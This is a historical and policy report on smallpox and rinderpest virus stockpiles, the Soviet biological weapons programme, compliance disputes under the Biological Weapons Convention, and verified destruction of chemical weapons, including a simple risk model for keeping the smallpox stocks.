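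Other scientists wanted to study the virus for its own sake. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argued that variola and vaccinia alter the human immune response in ways that scientists had barely begun to understand, and that further study might require intact virus. Damon and colleagues wanted to know why variola infects only people. These are good questions, but basic research has no natural end. Damon and colleagues acknowledged that hypotheses about the virus would be hard to prove, because the available animals are poor stand-ins for people and WHO does not allow genetic modification of variola.

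Mpox then gave the programme a more practical purpose. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths, according to WHO. Health services used MVA-BN widely, and studies of vaccinated people in the 2022 outbreak found that it gave substantial protection. But two trials in 2024, one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and an international one led by American researchers, found that tecovirimat did not heal patients' lesions faster than a placebo.

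Even the vaccine's success is a poor argument for keeping variola. Researchers can test drugs and vaccines against mpox using the mpox virus, which is still circulating and which many more laboratories are allowed to handle. Mpox patients benefited because governments feared smallpox enough to pay for products that few companies would have developed for mpox alone. Governments could have feared smallpox and funded those products even if Atlanta and Koltsovo had kept no virus.

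The policy of keeping the virus has outlasted several of its justifications. A government can have honest reasons for changing its mind over 30 years, and the anthrax attacks and the mpox outbreak were real events. But the more constant motive was probably strategic, since neither holder wanted to be without the virus while someone else might have it.

### Forgotten vials and hidden stocks

Peter Jahrling, a US Army virologist and one of the best-known opponents of destroying the official stocks, thought that smallpox virus almost certainly existed outside the two official laboratories. Kathleen Sebelius, the US health secretary, wrote in the *New York Times* in April 2011 that nobody had ever tried to verify that countries had destroyed or handed over their samples, and that undisclosed or forgotten stocks quite possibly existed.

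She was right about forgotten stocks. In June 2014, staff found old vials in a storage room of an FDA laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Sixteen were labelled as variola or looked suspicious, and CDC found live virus in six. Sequencing identified three known strains and one that nobody had recorded before. WHO had to witness the destruction, but the Ebola epidemic in West Africa left it short of staff with the necessary clearance, so the vials stayed in a secure freezer until February 2015.

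These vials are still in the news. The headline of Asher (2026), *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, makes them sound like a new discovery, but the article dates the discovery to 2014.

The South African case was much less alarming. The cloned fragments of variola DNA found in a laboratory there in 2013 could not infect anyone, so destroying them removed little danger. There have also been false alarms. In November 2021 a worker at a vaccine research site in Pennsylvania found frozen vials labelled "smallpox", but they contained vaccinia.

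The Bethesda vials show that a country with strict laboratory rules can lose track of live smallpox virus for decades. They are not evidence of whether an enemy has a secret stock. The evidence on that question is of a different kind and mostly concerns the Soviet programme. But even if someone released hidden virus, health workers would respond by tracing contacts and vaccinating them, which requires vaccinia, not variola. Any scientist who wanted live variola could get the spreading strain from patients.

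The official stocks can therefore help only through work that scientists do before an outbreak. That is a real benefit, because developing a drug can take more than a decade, which is too long to wait during an epidemic. But the benefit depends on the value of further research, and the existence of other stocks increases that value only if the research would improve the response.

### Is destruction final?

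Defenders of the stocks have often argued that destruction cannot be undone, but a government that keeps the virus can still destroy it later. In her article, Sebelius called destruction "an irrevocable action" and said that for now it would be "merely a symbolic act" that slowed research.

It often makes sense to delay an irreversible decision while new information is still coming in, and in 1999 a great deal was. But this argument applies equally well every year. Destroying the virus will be just as irreversible in 2040, and someone will always be able to imagine a use for it. A government that relies on irreversibility should therefore say what it expects to learn and when it would have learned enough. Each year of waiting also brings another chance of an accident.

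Gene synthesis has made destroying the smallpox stocks less final. The loss may not be permanent, which weakens the case for keeping them, but destruction would also achieve less because the world could no longer be sure that smallpox was gone for good. Moss and Smith emphasize this second effect, warning that synthesis "may undermine any decision to destroy existing isolates".

Jimmy Kolker, an American health official, told the Associated Press in 2014 that synthetic biology had made the government less sure its countermeasures would work, according to Grant's news report *Researchers* in *The Scientist*. His concern is a reason to keep improving drugs and vaccines, but it supports keeping variola only if that work requires live virus.

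### Escape and suspicion

Sebelius called the risk of keeping the samples "minuscule", and neither repository has had a known escape of smallpox. But VECTOR has had other accidents. In May 2004 a scientist there died after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus. A gas explosion in September 2019 injured a worker, though it happened away from the virus storage area and damaged no samples.

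The last person to die of smallpox caught it in 1978 in a building where scientists were studying the virus. After more than four decades without routine vaccination, most people now have no immunity, so the virus could spread much further if it escaped today than it did then. A mistake or a mechanical fault is enough to cause an escape, whereas an outside attack requires someone who has the virus and a motive to use it.

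D. A. Henderson, who had led WHO's eradication campaign, was the most prominent advocate of destroying the virus. He argued that a worldwide commitment to destroy it would effectively make possessing it a crime against humanity. He claimed this would add some safety, but not that he knew how much it would reduce the chance of an attack.

A scientist in Atlanta or Koltsovo may lawfully grow live variola for approved research, so a foreign government has to judge from the purpose of the work whether anything is wrong. If the United States and Russia had certified that they had destroyed their stocks, any live variola in either laboratory would be evidence of a broken promise.

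Lane (2011), in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, also thought that "political and ethical forces" favoured destroying the stocks. Lane had worked on the eradication campaign, and he supported destruction even though he was reviewing clinical questions that the research had left open.

Certificates would not remove suspicion, because a government could destroy its declared vials in front of witnesses and hide a few others. American officials presumably worried about this after learning of the Soviet weapons programme, and Russian officials could have the same worry about the United States. Neither side could confirm that the other's declaration was complete. But keeping the virus does not solve that problem either, since nobody can learn what is in a freezer in Siberia by keeping a collection in Atlanta.

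### A simple model of the choice

Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose that each year there is a chance q of a smallpox outbreak from an outside source, such as a hidden stock, and that more research with live virus would avert a share D of the harm from that outbreak. Suppose also that each year there is a chance r that virus from the official stock escapes and causes an outbreak. Assume that every outbreak would cause the same harm, H.

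Keeping the virus then prevents an expected harm of q × D × H each year and causes an expected harm of r × H. H cancels, so keeping the virus prevents more expected harm than it causes if qD is greater than r.

D includes only the benefit of future research. It excludes existing drugs, vaccines and sequences, which would remain if the virus were destroyed. If q is 1 in 1,000 and D is 5%, then qD is 1 in 20,000, and keeping the virus is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an escape is lower than that. These numbers are illustrative, and different assumptions would change the limit considerably.

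| Assumption | Keeping pays if the yearly chance of escape is below |
|---|---|
| q = 1 in 1,000 and D = 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| D falls to 1% because most research is finished | 1 in 100,000 |
| An outside outbreak does ten times the harm of an escape | 1 in 2,000 |
| The holder counts only a tenth of the harm from an escape | 1 in 2,000 |
| Three years of research avert 5% of the harm for 15 years | 1 in 4,000 |

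Nobody knows whether the repositories meet any of these limits. They have been the only authorized holders since 1984, and there has been no known escape in those 42 years. Even if the yearly chance of an escape were 1 in 20, there would be about a 12% chance of going 42 years without one, so the safety record is not enough to tell a risk of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 20,000. Inspectors can judge whether the laboratories are well run, but they cannot measure a probability that small. The value of q is just as uncertain, and someone who believes that a hostile state has a hidden stock might reasonably choose 1 in 100.

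A government that holds the virus may accept a higher risk of escape than is justified for the world as a whole. It might fear an attack on its own cities but expect its vaccine stockpile to contain an escape at home, leaving most of the victims in poorer countries. If it gives full weight to the harm from an attack but only a tenth to the harm from an escape, it will tolerate a yearly escape risk of up to 1 in 2,000. When the true risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, the government will think the virus worth keeping even though the expected harm to the world outweighs the benefit. (If it discounted both kinds of outbreak equally, the limit would not change.) This may partly explain why African governments pressed for a deadline in 2006 while the United States and Russia resisted one.

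A short research programme is easier to justify than permanent retention. Accepting three years of risk can lead to a drug that remains useful long after the virus is gone. The World Health Assembly agreed to roughly this in 1999. As the research nears completion, D falls and the limit tightens, so a government using this model would grow less willing to keep the virus. In practice, the Assembly did the opposite and dropped its fixed date for destroying the virus.

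The model leaves out Henderson's concern. If keeping the stocks makes another state more likely to seek or hide the virus, r must also include the extra yearly chance of an outbreak. The model also treats the two collections as one. The second laboratory adds its own risk of an escape and probably repeats some of the first one's research, so two collections are harder to justify than one. But neither government is likely to give up its collection while the other keeps one.

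On the medical evidence alone, the case for keeping the virus now looks weak. D was probably substantial in 1999 and is probably small today. Someone could still argue for keeping it by assuming a high chance of attack and very safe laboratories, but nobody can check either assumption.

### The cattle virus

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, is the only infectious disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. The virus is related to the measles virus. An epidemic in the 1890s killed 80% to 90% of the cattle in eastern and southern Africa, and the famine that followed killed about a third of Ethiopia's population, according to BBC News' *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. The last recorded outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011. Rinderpest has little military value because it does not infect people,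 but a saboteur could use it to do great economic damage.

*Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era* (Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues, 2013) combined a 2011 survey of veterinary authorities and laboratories with earlier records, and found that 44 laboratories in 35 countries still held rinderpest material. The estimate rises to about 41 countries after allowing for those that had supplied no information.

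Most of this material was fairly harmless. All but one of the 35 countries had weakened strains, mainly as vaccine or seed for making it, and 11 had field strains that could spread between animals. Some laboratories also wanted the virus for basic research or for making diagnostic tests. Official inventories were poor. Fourteen national authorities said they had a complete list of their country's stocks, but 43% of them had left out types of virus that their own laboratories reported.

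The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) approved a few secure laboratories to hold the rinderpest virus and asked everyone else to destroy their samples or send them there. Some scientists objected, as WOAH acknowledges, that destroying the samples would lose genetic data and intellectual property. The agencies responded with a project called Sequence and Destroy, in which laboratories recorded the genome of each virus before destroying the samples.

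The Pirbright Institute in England, which held most of the world's laboratory samples of rinderpest virus, led the project. On 14 June 2019 its scientists destroyed the last of their archive, bringing the total destroyed to more than 2,500 samples, according to the institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019). Michael Baron, a rinderpest expert at Pirbright, said the greatest risk of the disease returning came from a laboratory accident, which could happen even if nobody was working on the virus. The word "final" in the title is a slight overstatement, because the project allowed laboratories to keep a minimal number of reference samples.

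Pirbright also destroyed nearly all of its physical stock of rinderpest but deliberately kept the ability to recreate the virus. Its scientists sequenced the collection so that they could destroy the stocks "while maintaining the ability to recover the various viruses if ever required", as King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues (2020) explain in *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates*. The United States had offered to do the same with smallpox in 1990.

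The number of countries with rinderpest material had fallen from 35 to 12 by 2021, according to *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022). This net fall includes countries that sent their material elsewhere as well as those that destroyed it. By April 2024, only five laboratories outside the approved group still had any, according to FAO (2024).

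The laboratories that still held rinderpest virus often had no strong reason for keeping it. Budke and colleagues interviewed representatives of 11 of the 14 institutes that still held material in 2021. Several directors did not know exactly what was in their stocks, which were simply in storage. Two of the six unapproved institutes had no plans to destroy or transfer theirs. One approved laboratory discovered rinderpest in samples of a different livestock virus, probably because staff had handled both in the late 1990s. The laboratory destroyed the contaminated samples.

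Eight approved laboratories in seven countries now hold rinderpest virus, according to WOAH's draft resolution *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026). Laboratories in China, Ethiopia, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States may store material other than vaccine stocks. A French laboratory and a second Japanese one may store only vaccine and what they need to make it. The draft would extend these approvals for three years, and WOAH (2026) lists a resolution with the same title among its final resolutions for June 2026.

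So laboratories do keep viruses of little military value, because the viruses might be useful, because destroying them takes effort, or because nobody has checked what is in the freezer. But they gave them up fairly readily once the agencies offered to preserve the data, help with the destruction and store what remained. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency even helped pay for Pirbright's project, although the US government has refused to destroy its own smallpox virus.

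The medical case for keeping rinderpest virus is stronger than the case for keeping smallpox virus. Rinderpest vaccine is a weakened form of the virus, and research since 2011 has found that the vaccine for a related disease of sheep and goats does not protect cattle against rinderpest. The agencies therefore want to keep vaccine strains in case the disease returns, but they class field strains as "non-essential" and say that laboratories should destroy them. Smallpox vaccine contains no variola, so under a similar rule laboratories would keep no live variola.

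## Which states kept biological weapons after renouncing them?

On 25 November 1969, before there was a treaty against possessing biological weapons, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use them, even in retaliation, and would dispose of its stocks. His order to officials, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), confined American work to research and development for defence.

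The same order let the United States keep its chemical weapons. Nixon renounced only their first use, so American forces could still retaliate with them, and he exempted tear gas and herbicides, which those forces were using in Vietnam. He evidently had no general objection to such weapons and gave up the ones the country could most easily do without.

Nixon's officials had spent months reviewing the subject. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the declassified papers, lists a ten-page summary of the review. Officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use. A commander could not control where a cloud of germs drifted, and enemy soldiers might go on fighting for days before they fell ill. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it did not need biological weapons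 to retaliate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, did not.

Officials also feared, rightly, that American research would help other countries make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a paper submitted to Congress, Leitenberg (2014) writes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme. The US military had even published technical details of its biological munitions.

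The November order did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. On 14 February 1970 Nixon ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and of any toxin stocks not needed for defensive research.

The United States seems to have kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, with one small exception. The Army destroyed its weapons in 1971 and 1972, and part of its laboratory complex at Fort Detrick, Maryland, became a cancer research centre. Senator Charles Mathias later said that the staff had destroyed the agents once and then repeated the process three or four times, much of it in public, to impress other countries. No foreign inspectors checked the destruction. The Army also kept a defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, so the United States retained much of its know-how. But according to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence apparently never found a place where an American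 offensive programme could have continued.

### The toxin in the vault

From 1952 the CIA paid scientists at Fort Detrick to develop and store poisons for covert operations. In May 1975 CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault in one of the agency's buildings. These details come from *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of the Church Committee's September 1975 hearings. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the hearings, cited a CIA official's estimate that this much shellfish toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if given by mouth.

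The CIA had first wanted the toxin for suicide devices, because it killed faster than cyanide. Gary Powers, whose U-2 spy plane was shot down over the Soviet Union in 1960, carried some on a tiny drill bit hidden in a silver dollar. The agency also had dart guns that could deliver poison silently. William Colby, the CIA director in 1975, acknowledged that the purpose was partly offensive.

Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's Chemistry Branch, read about Nixon's decisions in the newspapers. In February 1970 he drafted a memo proposing to move the agency's stockpile from Fort Detrick to a private laboratory. His superior, Sidney Gottlieb, rejected the idea and ended the project. Some days later an Army employee called to ask whether Gordon wanted to keep 5 grams of shellfish toxin before the Army listed it for destruction. Gordon consulted two colleagues and accepted. The delivery also contained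 more than 5 grams of the Army's own toxin, which Gordon said he learned about only in 1975.

Richard Helms, the CIA director in 1970, testified that he and his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, had told Gottlieb to end the programme and get rid of the material. They gave the instructions orally. Gordon testified that he never received an order to destroy anything. Colby, however, said that a former branch chief, apparently Gordon, remembered passing on an instruction to destroy the CIA's material at Fort Detrick but leaving out the toxin because it was already in the vault.

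The witnesses agreed that no senior official knew. Gordon said that only he, his project officer and a consultant had decided to keep the toxin, and that none of them told Gottlieb. The CIA had no inventory of the vault. When Church asked Helms who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms answered, "I read about it in the newspapers." He also did not recall telling the White House group that reviewed biological weapons that the CIA had any.

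Gordon argued that shellfish toxin was a chemical and that Nixon's orders applied only to the Defense Department. Both arguments were weak. A White House memorandum of 20 February 1970 renounced toxins whether they came from living things or from chemical synthesis, and its addressees included the CIA director. Gordon had not seen the secret memorandum, but he had a copy of the public announcement, which also covered synthesized toxins.

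The better explanation is that he and his colleagues valued the toxin. Extracting it was slow and expensive, and they knew there would be no more. Sayre Stevens, a CIA science official, said they "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". Nobody did research with it in the next five years.

The three men had disobeyed a presidential order since 1970, but Church exaggerated when he told the hearing that the agency had also defied an international commitment for five years. The Biological Weapons Convention had come into force only eight weeks before the discovery, and its deadline for destroying stocks was still seven months away.

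The president had ordered the toxin destroyed without knowing about this stock. It came to light because Colby had repeatedly told staff to report questionable past activities, and a retired officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project. An outside inspector would have had little chance of finding a few small bottles in a locked storeroom.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, but it changed its position in 1971 and signed the convention on 10 April 1972. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, so Soviet leaders were planning to break the treaty before they signed it.

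The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and was doing badly in the late 1960s. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) cites Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, who claimed that military commanders had considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons far more useful. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

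Yuri Ovchinnikov and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov did most to revive the programme. Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist, persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Smirnov had promoted biological weapons for decades. Zilinskas thinks biologists deliberately "played the military card" to bring modern genetics into Soviet science, because the armed forces could get money that a civilian institute could not. Soviet leaders seem to have relied on people who stood to gain from a larger programme, whereas in Washington officials with no stake in the laboratories could ask what biological weapons were for.

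The expansion created Biopreparat, an officially civilian organization. It gave scientists a respectable reason to buy equipment and work with dangerous microbes, while its secret programme, code-named Ferment, tried to create new strains for use against people. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the main history, a book of about 900 pages published in 2012. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the book draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents.

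Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the defence, agriculture and health ministries, as well as a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000.

At least seven or eight plants stood ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership expected a major war, so a count of filled bombs would have missed most of this capacity. The genetic work achieved less than its budget would suggest. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but its stockpiles still consisted of ordinary, genetically unmodified strains.

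### Smallpox as a weapon

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, and it donated vaccine for the campaign. Its military was also developing the virus as a weapon, which Zilinskas calls perhaps the most powerful weapon the programme produced before the expansion.

According to Zilinskas, virus from an open-air test on Vozrozhdeniye Island infected a scientist on a passing research ship, who took the disease home to the port of Aralsk. He dates the outbreak to 1972 and reports 11 further cases and five deaths. Most accounts, including an earlier study he helped edit, date it to 1971 and give ten cases and three deaths. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to WHO.

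The most frightening claims about smallpox come from Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), a former first deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He described a stockpile of many tons and preparations to load the virus into intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a warhead for this purpose. He concludes that Soviet aircraft could not have delivered biological weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. Alibek knew Biopreparat well, but the missiles belonged to the armed forces, and Biopreparat staff were seldom cleared to know about military plans.

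### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Beginning in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, some of it sold illegally. American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

Anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people can catch it from bad meat, which gave the official story some credibility. In 1988 Soviet doctors, including Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological defence programme, presented this explanation to scientists in the United States. Several Western experts found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised Nixon's officials to give up biological weapons. By about 1990 the Soviet government had begun to offer a few more details, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms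 Control Compliance*.

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Meselson took a team to the city to find out from families where the victims had been. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and that animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. Tissue samples kept by two local pathologists showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

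This is the strongest evidence in the Soviet case because it does not depend on a defector or an official confession. It shows that the anthrax spread through the air from the military site. Zilinskas adds that the site mainly mass-produced pathogens for weapons, and that after the accident the authorities moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan instead of ending it.

### Denial and admission

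In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the organization. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, according to Leitenberg.

Gorbachev denied that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but Soviet papers that reached researchers in 2006 show that he knew about it. They also show that officials had been discussing it since November 1986, under the name "Special Problems", and had proposed destroying the stockpiles but keeping everything else. The military could have used the remaining laboratories and reserve plants to make new stocks later. Even so, the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

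American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts said all the work was defensive, but the visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain that way. At VECTOR, now the Russian smallpox repository, a staff member mentioned work with smallpox virus. That December, Soviet officials visited former biological weapons sites in the United States. Alibek, who was among them, later wrote that the visit convinced him the American programme had ended.

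President Boris Yeltsin admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and promised to abolish it. He did not replace the military officials who had run it. After more defectors reported that work was continuing, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Trilateral Statement in September 1992, in which they agreed to allow visits to each other's sites.

The first visits were to civilian sites. Russian teams chose to see plants owned by the drug company Pfizer in the United States, one of which had begun as a wartime factory for biological weapons, and their hosts resented the implied accusation. Visits to military laboratories were supposed to follow, but the process failed at that stage. Russia demanded equal access to American and British military sites, including some in other countries, and the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames the failure on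 the Russian negotiators and on Yeltsin's loss of interest.

Foreign funding achieved more than the visits did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, which gave them access to the sites. Leitenberg accepts that these facilities switched to legitimate research and commerce. But no outsider has been able to examine the defence ministry's three main biological laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials again claimed that the Soviet programme had always been defensive.

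The evidence for different parts of this history varies a good deal.

| Claim | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax escaped from Compound 19 | Map of victims, wind records, tissue samples | Very firm |
| Gorbachev knew of the programme | Central Committee papers | Very firm |
| Biopreparat hid weapons research | Defectors, many later interviews, site visits, Yeltsin's admission | Firm |
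| The programme employed 65,000 people | Interviews and estimates | Approximate |
| Brezhnev's motives for expanding it | Recollections of people outside the inner circle | Weak |
| Smallpox was meant for intercontinental missiles | Mainly Alibek | Doubtful |

The decrees that began the expansion remain secret. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers did not take part in the highest-level decisions, so they could describe their work much better than the leadership's reasons for wanting it.

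### Why the treaty failed to catch it

The Soviet Union had by far the largest illegal programme, but not the only one. South Africa joined the convention in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, made biological weapons in the 1980s.

With no inspectorate, other governments had to rely on spies, satellites and defectors. Leitenberg says that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from Britain's original draft of the treaty. Other accounts say Britain proposed investigating complaints through the United Nations, not routine inspections. Either version would have been stronger than the final text, which let the Soviet Union veto any Security Council investigation of itself. Nixon's officials accepted the weak text partly because they thought biological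 weapons had so little military value that a country would gain little by cheating.

Routine inspections might not have caught the Soviet Union either, because much of its work was legitimate. The military institute at Kirov, which led Soviet research on biological weapons, also developed anthrax vaccines for humans and animals. Veterinarians used the animal vaccine widely, and anthrax deaths among Soviet farm animals fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960, according to Zilinskas.

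An inspector at Kirov would have seen a real vaccine programme. Defensive work there included estimating what an enemy's weapons might do, which required some of the same knowledge as designing them. Large production plants or munitions tests would have been stronger evidence of a weapons programme than research was, but the inspector would have had to know where to look for them.

Many Soviet scientists also believed that the Americans were cheating, a belief the United States had encouraged. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. White House officials learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

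Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a suggestion in Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history that this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the leadership's decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he had seen never mention it, but they begin in 1986, so they are weak evidence about 1971. He relied more on interviews with former officials and scientists. Both views can be right, since a leadership that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax because of a false report. The deception was reckless either way, because it gave the Soviet Union a reason to doubt one of the few arms control promises the United States had clearly kept.

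### The dispute over protective research

Nixon's 1969 order allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it, and the convention leaves room for similar research by permitting protective work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed how far American agencies had gone with such research.

In a project called Clear Vision, the CIA built a copy of a Soviet bomblet and tested it without live agent. In Project Bacchus, the Defense Department assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless microbes. In Project Jefferson, defence intelligence officials planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

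The US government said that all three were defensive and therefore legal. Critics, including former American officials, replied that the treaty does not permit all defensive work. Its exception for protective purposes covers agents and toxins, but Article I separately bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no such exception.

On this reading Jefferson is the easiest to defend, because testing a vaccine against a small amount of a known threat is an obvious protective purpose. The bomblet is much harder to defend, because it was a working copy of a weapon plainly designed for hostile purposes. The government could argue that the copy itself had no hostile purpose, since the CIA built it to study an enemy's weapon and never intended to use it. But if the treaty depends on the maker's intentions, it is very difficult for others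 to check compliance.

The United States made the problem worse by keeping these projects secret. It left them out of the yearly declarations about defensive programmes that treaty members had agreed to exchange. American officials would surely have called it a violation if the Soviet Union had secretly built and tested an American bomblet. The projects show how much a government can do under the heading of defence, but they do not show that the United States had returned to making biological weapons, and nobody has produced evidence of a stockpile.

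The revelations came six weeks after the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations, visits and an inspectorate to the convention. Talks on the protocol had lasted more than six years. American officials argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of defence laboratories and drug companies. After the revelations, its supporters could point out that the United States had secret work of its own to protect.

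### Accusations since 2001

The biological weapons section of the State Department's yearly compliance report (2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to the Washington Times (2025), the report warned that Russia, North Korea and Iran were doing research that raised concerns about the treaty. The newspaper also reported that China's military was continuing biological and toxin research with possible military uses, partly with the help of AI. The word "concerns" understates the charge against Russia, because the 2021 edition assessed that both Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and later editions repeated this.

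The public reports contain little of the intelligence behind these judgements, so outsiders cannot test them. The Russian government rejects the judgements. In 2021 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the report lacked conclusive evidence and called it "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

Some of the suspicion comes from Russia's own statements. In 2012 Putin wrote about developing weapons based on new physical principles, including "genetic" ones. His defence minister told him that a plan was in preparation, and the government later deleted the remark from the public transcript, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Biosecurity in Putin's Russia*, by Zilinskas and Mauger. A genetic weapon would presumably violate the convention. But the list also included "psychophysical" weapons, and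 it may have been more a boast than a description of a real programme.

The military institute at Sergiev Posad, north-east of Moscow, was the centre of Soviet research on viruses as weapons, including smallpox. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published satellite pictures showing about ten new buildings there, some of which appeared to have features of laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. Russian officials describe the institute's work as defence against diseases such as Ebola. That work would need the same kind of building, so satellite pictures cannot show whether the laboratories are for weapons or defence. A visit might help, but this is one of the three sites that Russia refused to open in the 1990s.

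After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories did public health work and that American money had helped make them safer. The UN's disarmament chief said her office knew of no biological weapons programme there. That autumn Russia became the first country to use Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, asking the Security Council to set up an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

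Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in December 2022 to resume talks on verification. They set up a working group and, according to the convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), scheduled a three-day meeting for each year from 2023 to 2026. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but its talks continued into 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

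In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might help analysts notice odd purchases, publications or building work, but it could not give inspectors access to Sergiev Posad. The convention's members are due to hold their next full review by the end of 2027.

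## Has inspected destruction of chemical weapons worked?

Eight countries have declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, and all of it has been destroyed. Workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last item, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023, Israel National News reported. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

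Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States almost 28,000. Syria had about 1,300 and India about 1,000. The rest belonged to Albania, Iraq, Libya and a country that asked the OPCW not to name it, almost certainly South Korea.

The total leaves out weapons held by countries that never joined the treaty, including North Korea, which outside analysts think has thousands of tonnes. It also leaves out anything that members failed to declare.

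### From declaration to destruction

A new member declares its agents, quantities and munitions, and the location of every store and production plant. Inspectors visit each store and compare its contents with the declaration. They can seal the bunkers or install monitoring equipment so that they would notice if someone removed a shell between visits. The member draws up a plan for destroying the weapons, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council approves the arrangements for each site.

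Inspectors stay at a destruction plant while it is running. They count the munitions going in, check how much agent the workers drain from them, and sample the residue. Most plants either burn the agent or break it down with water or caustic chemicals. The treaty forbids dumping weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits, as armies had done for decades. The state that owns the weapons pays for the destruction and the inspections.

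Original members had ten years to destroy their most dangerous weapons, with smaller targets along the way.

| Share destroyed | Treaty deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | 1997 | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | 2023 | 2017 |

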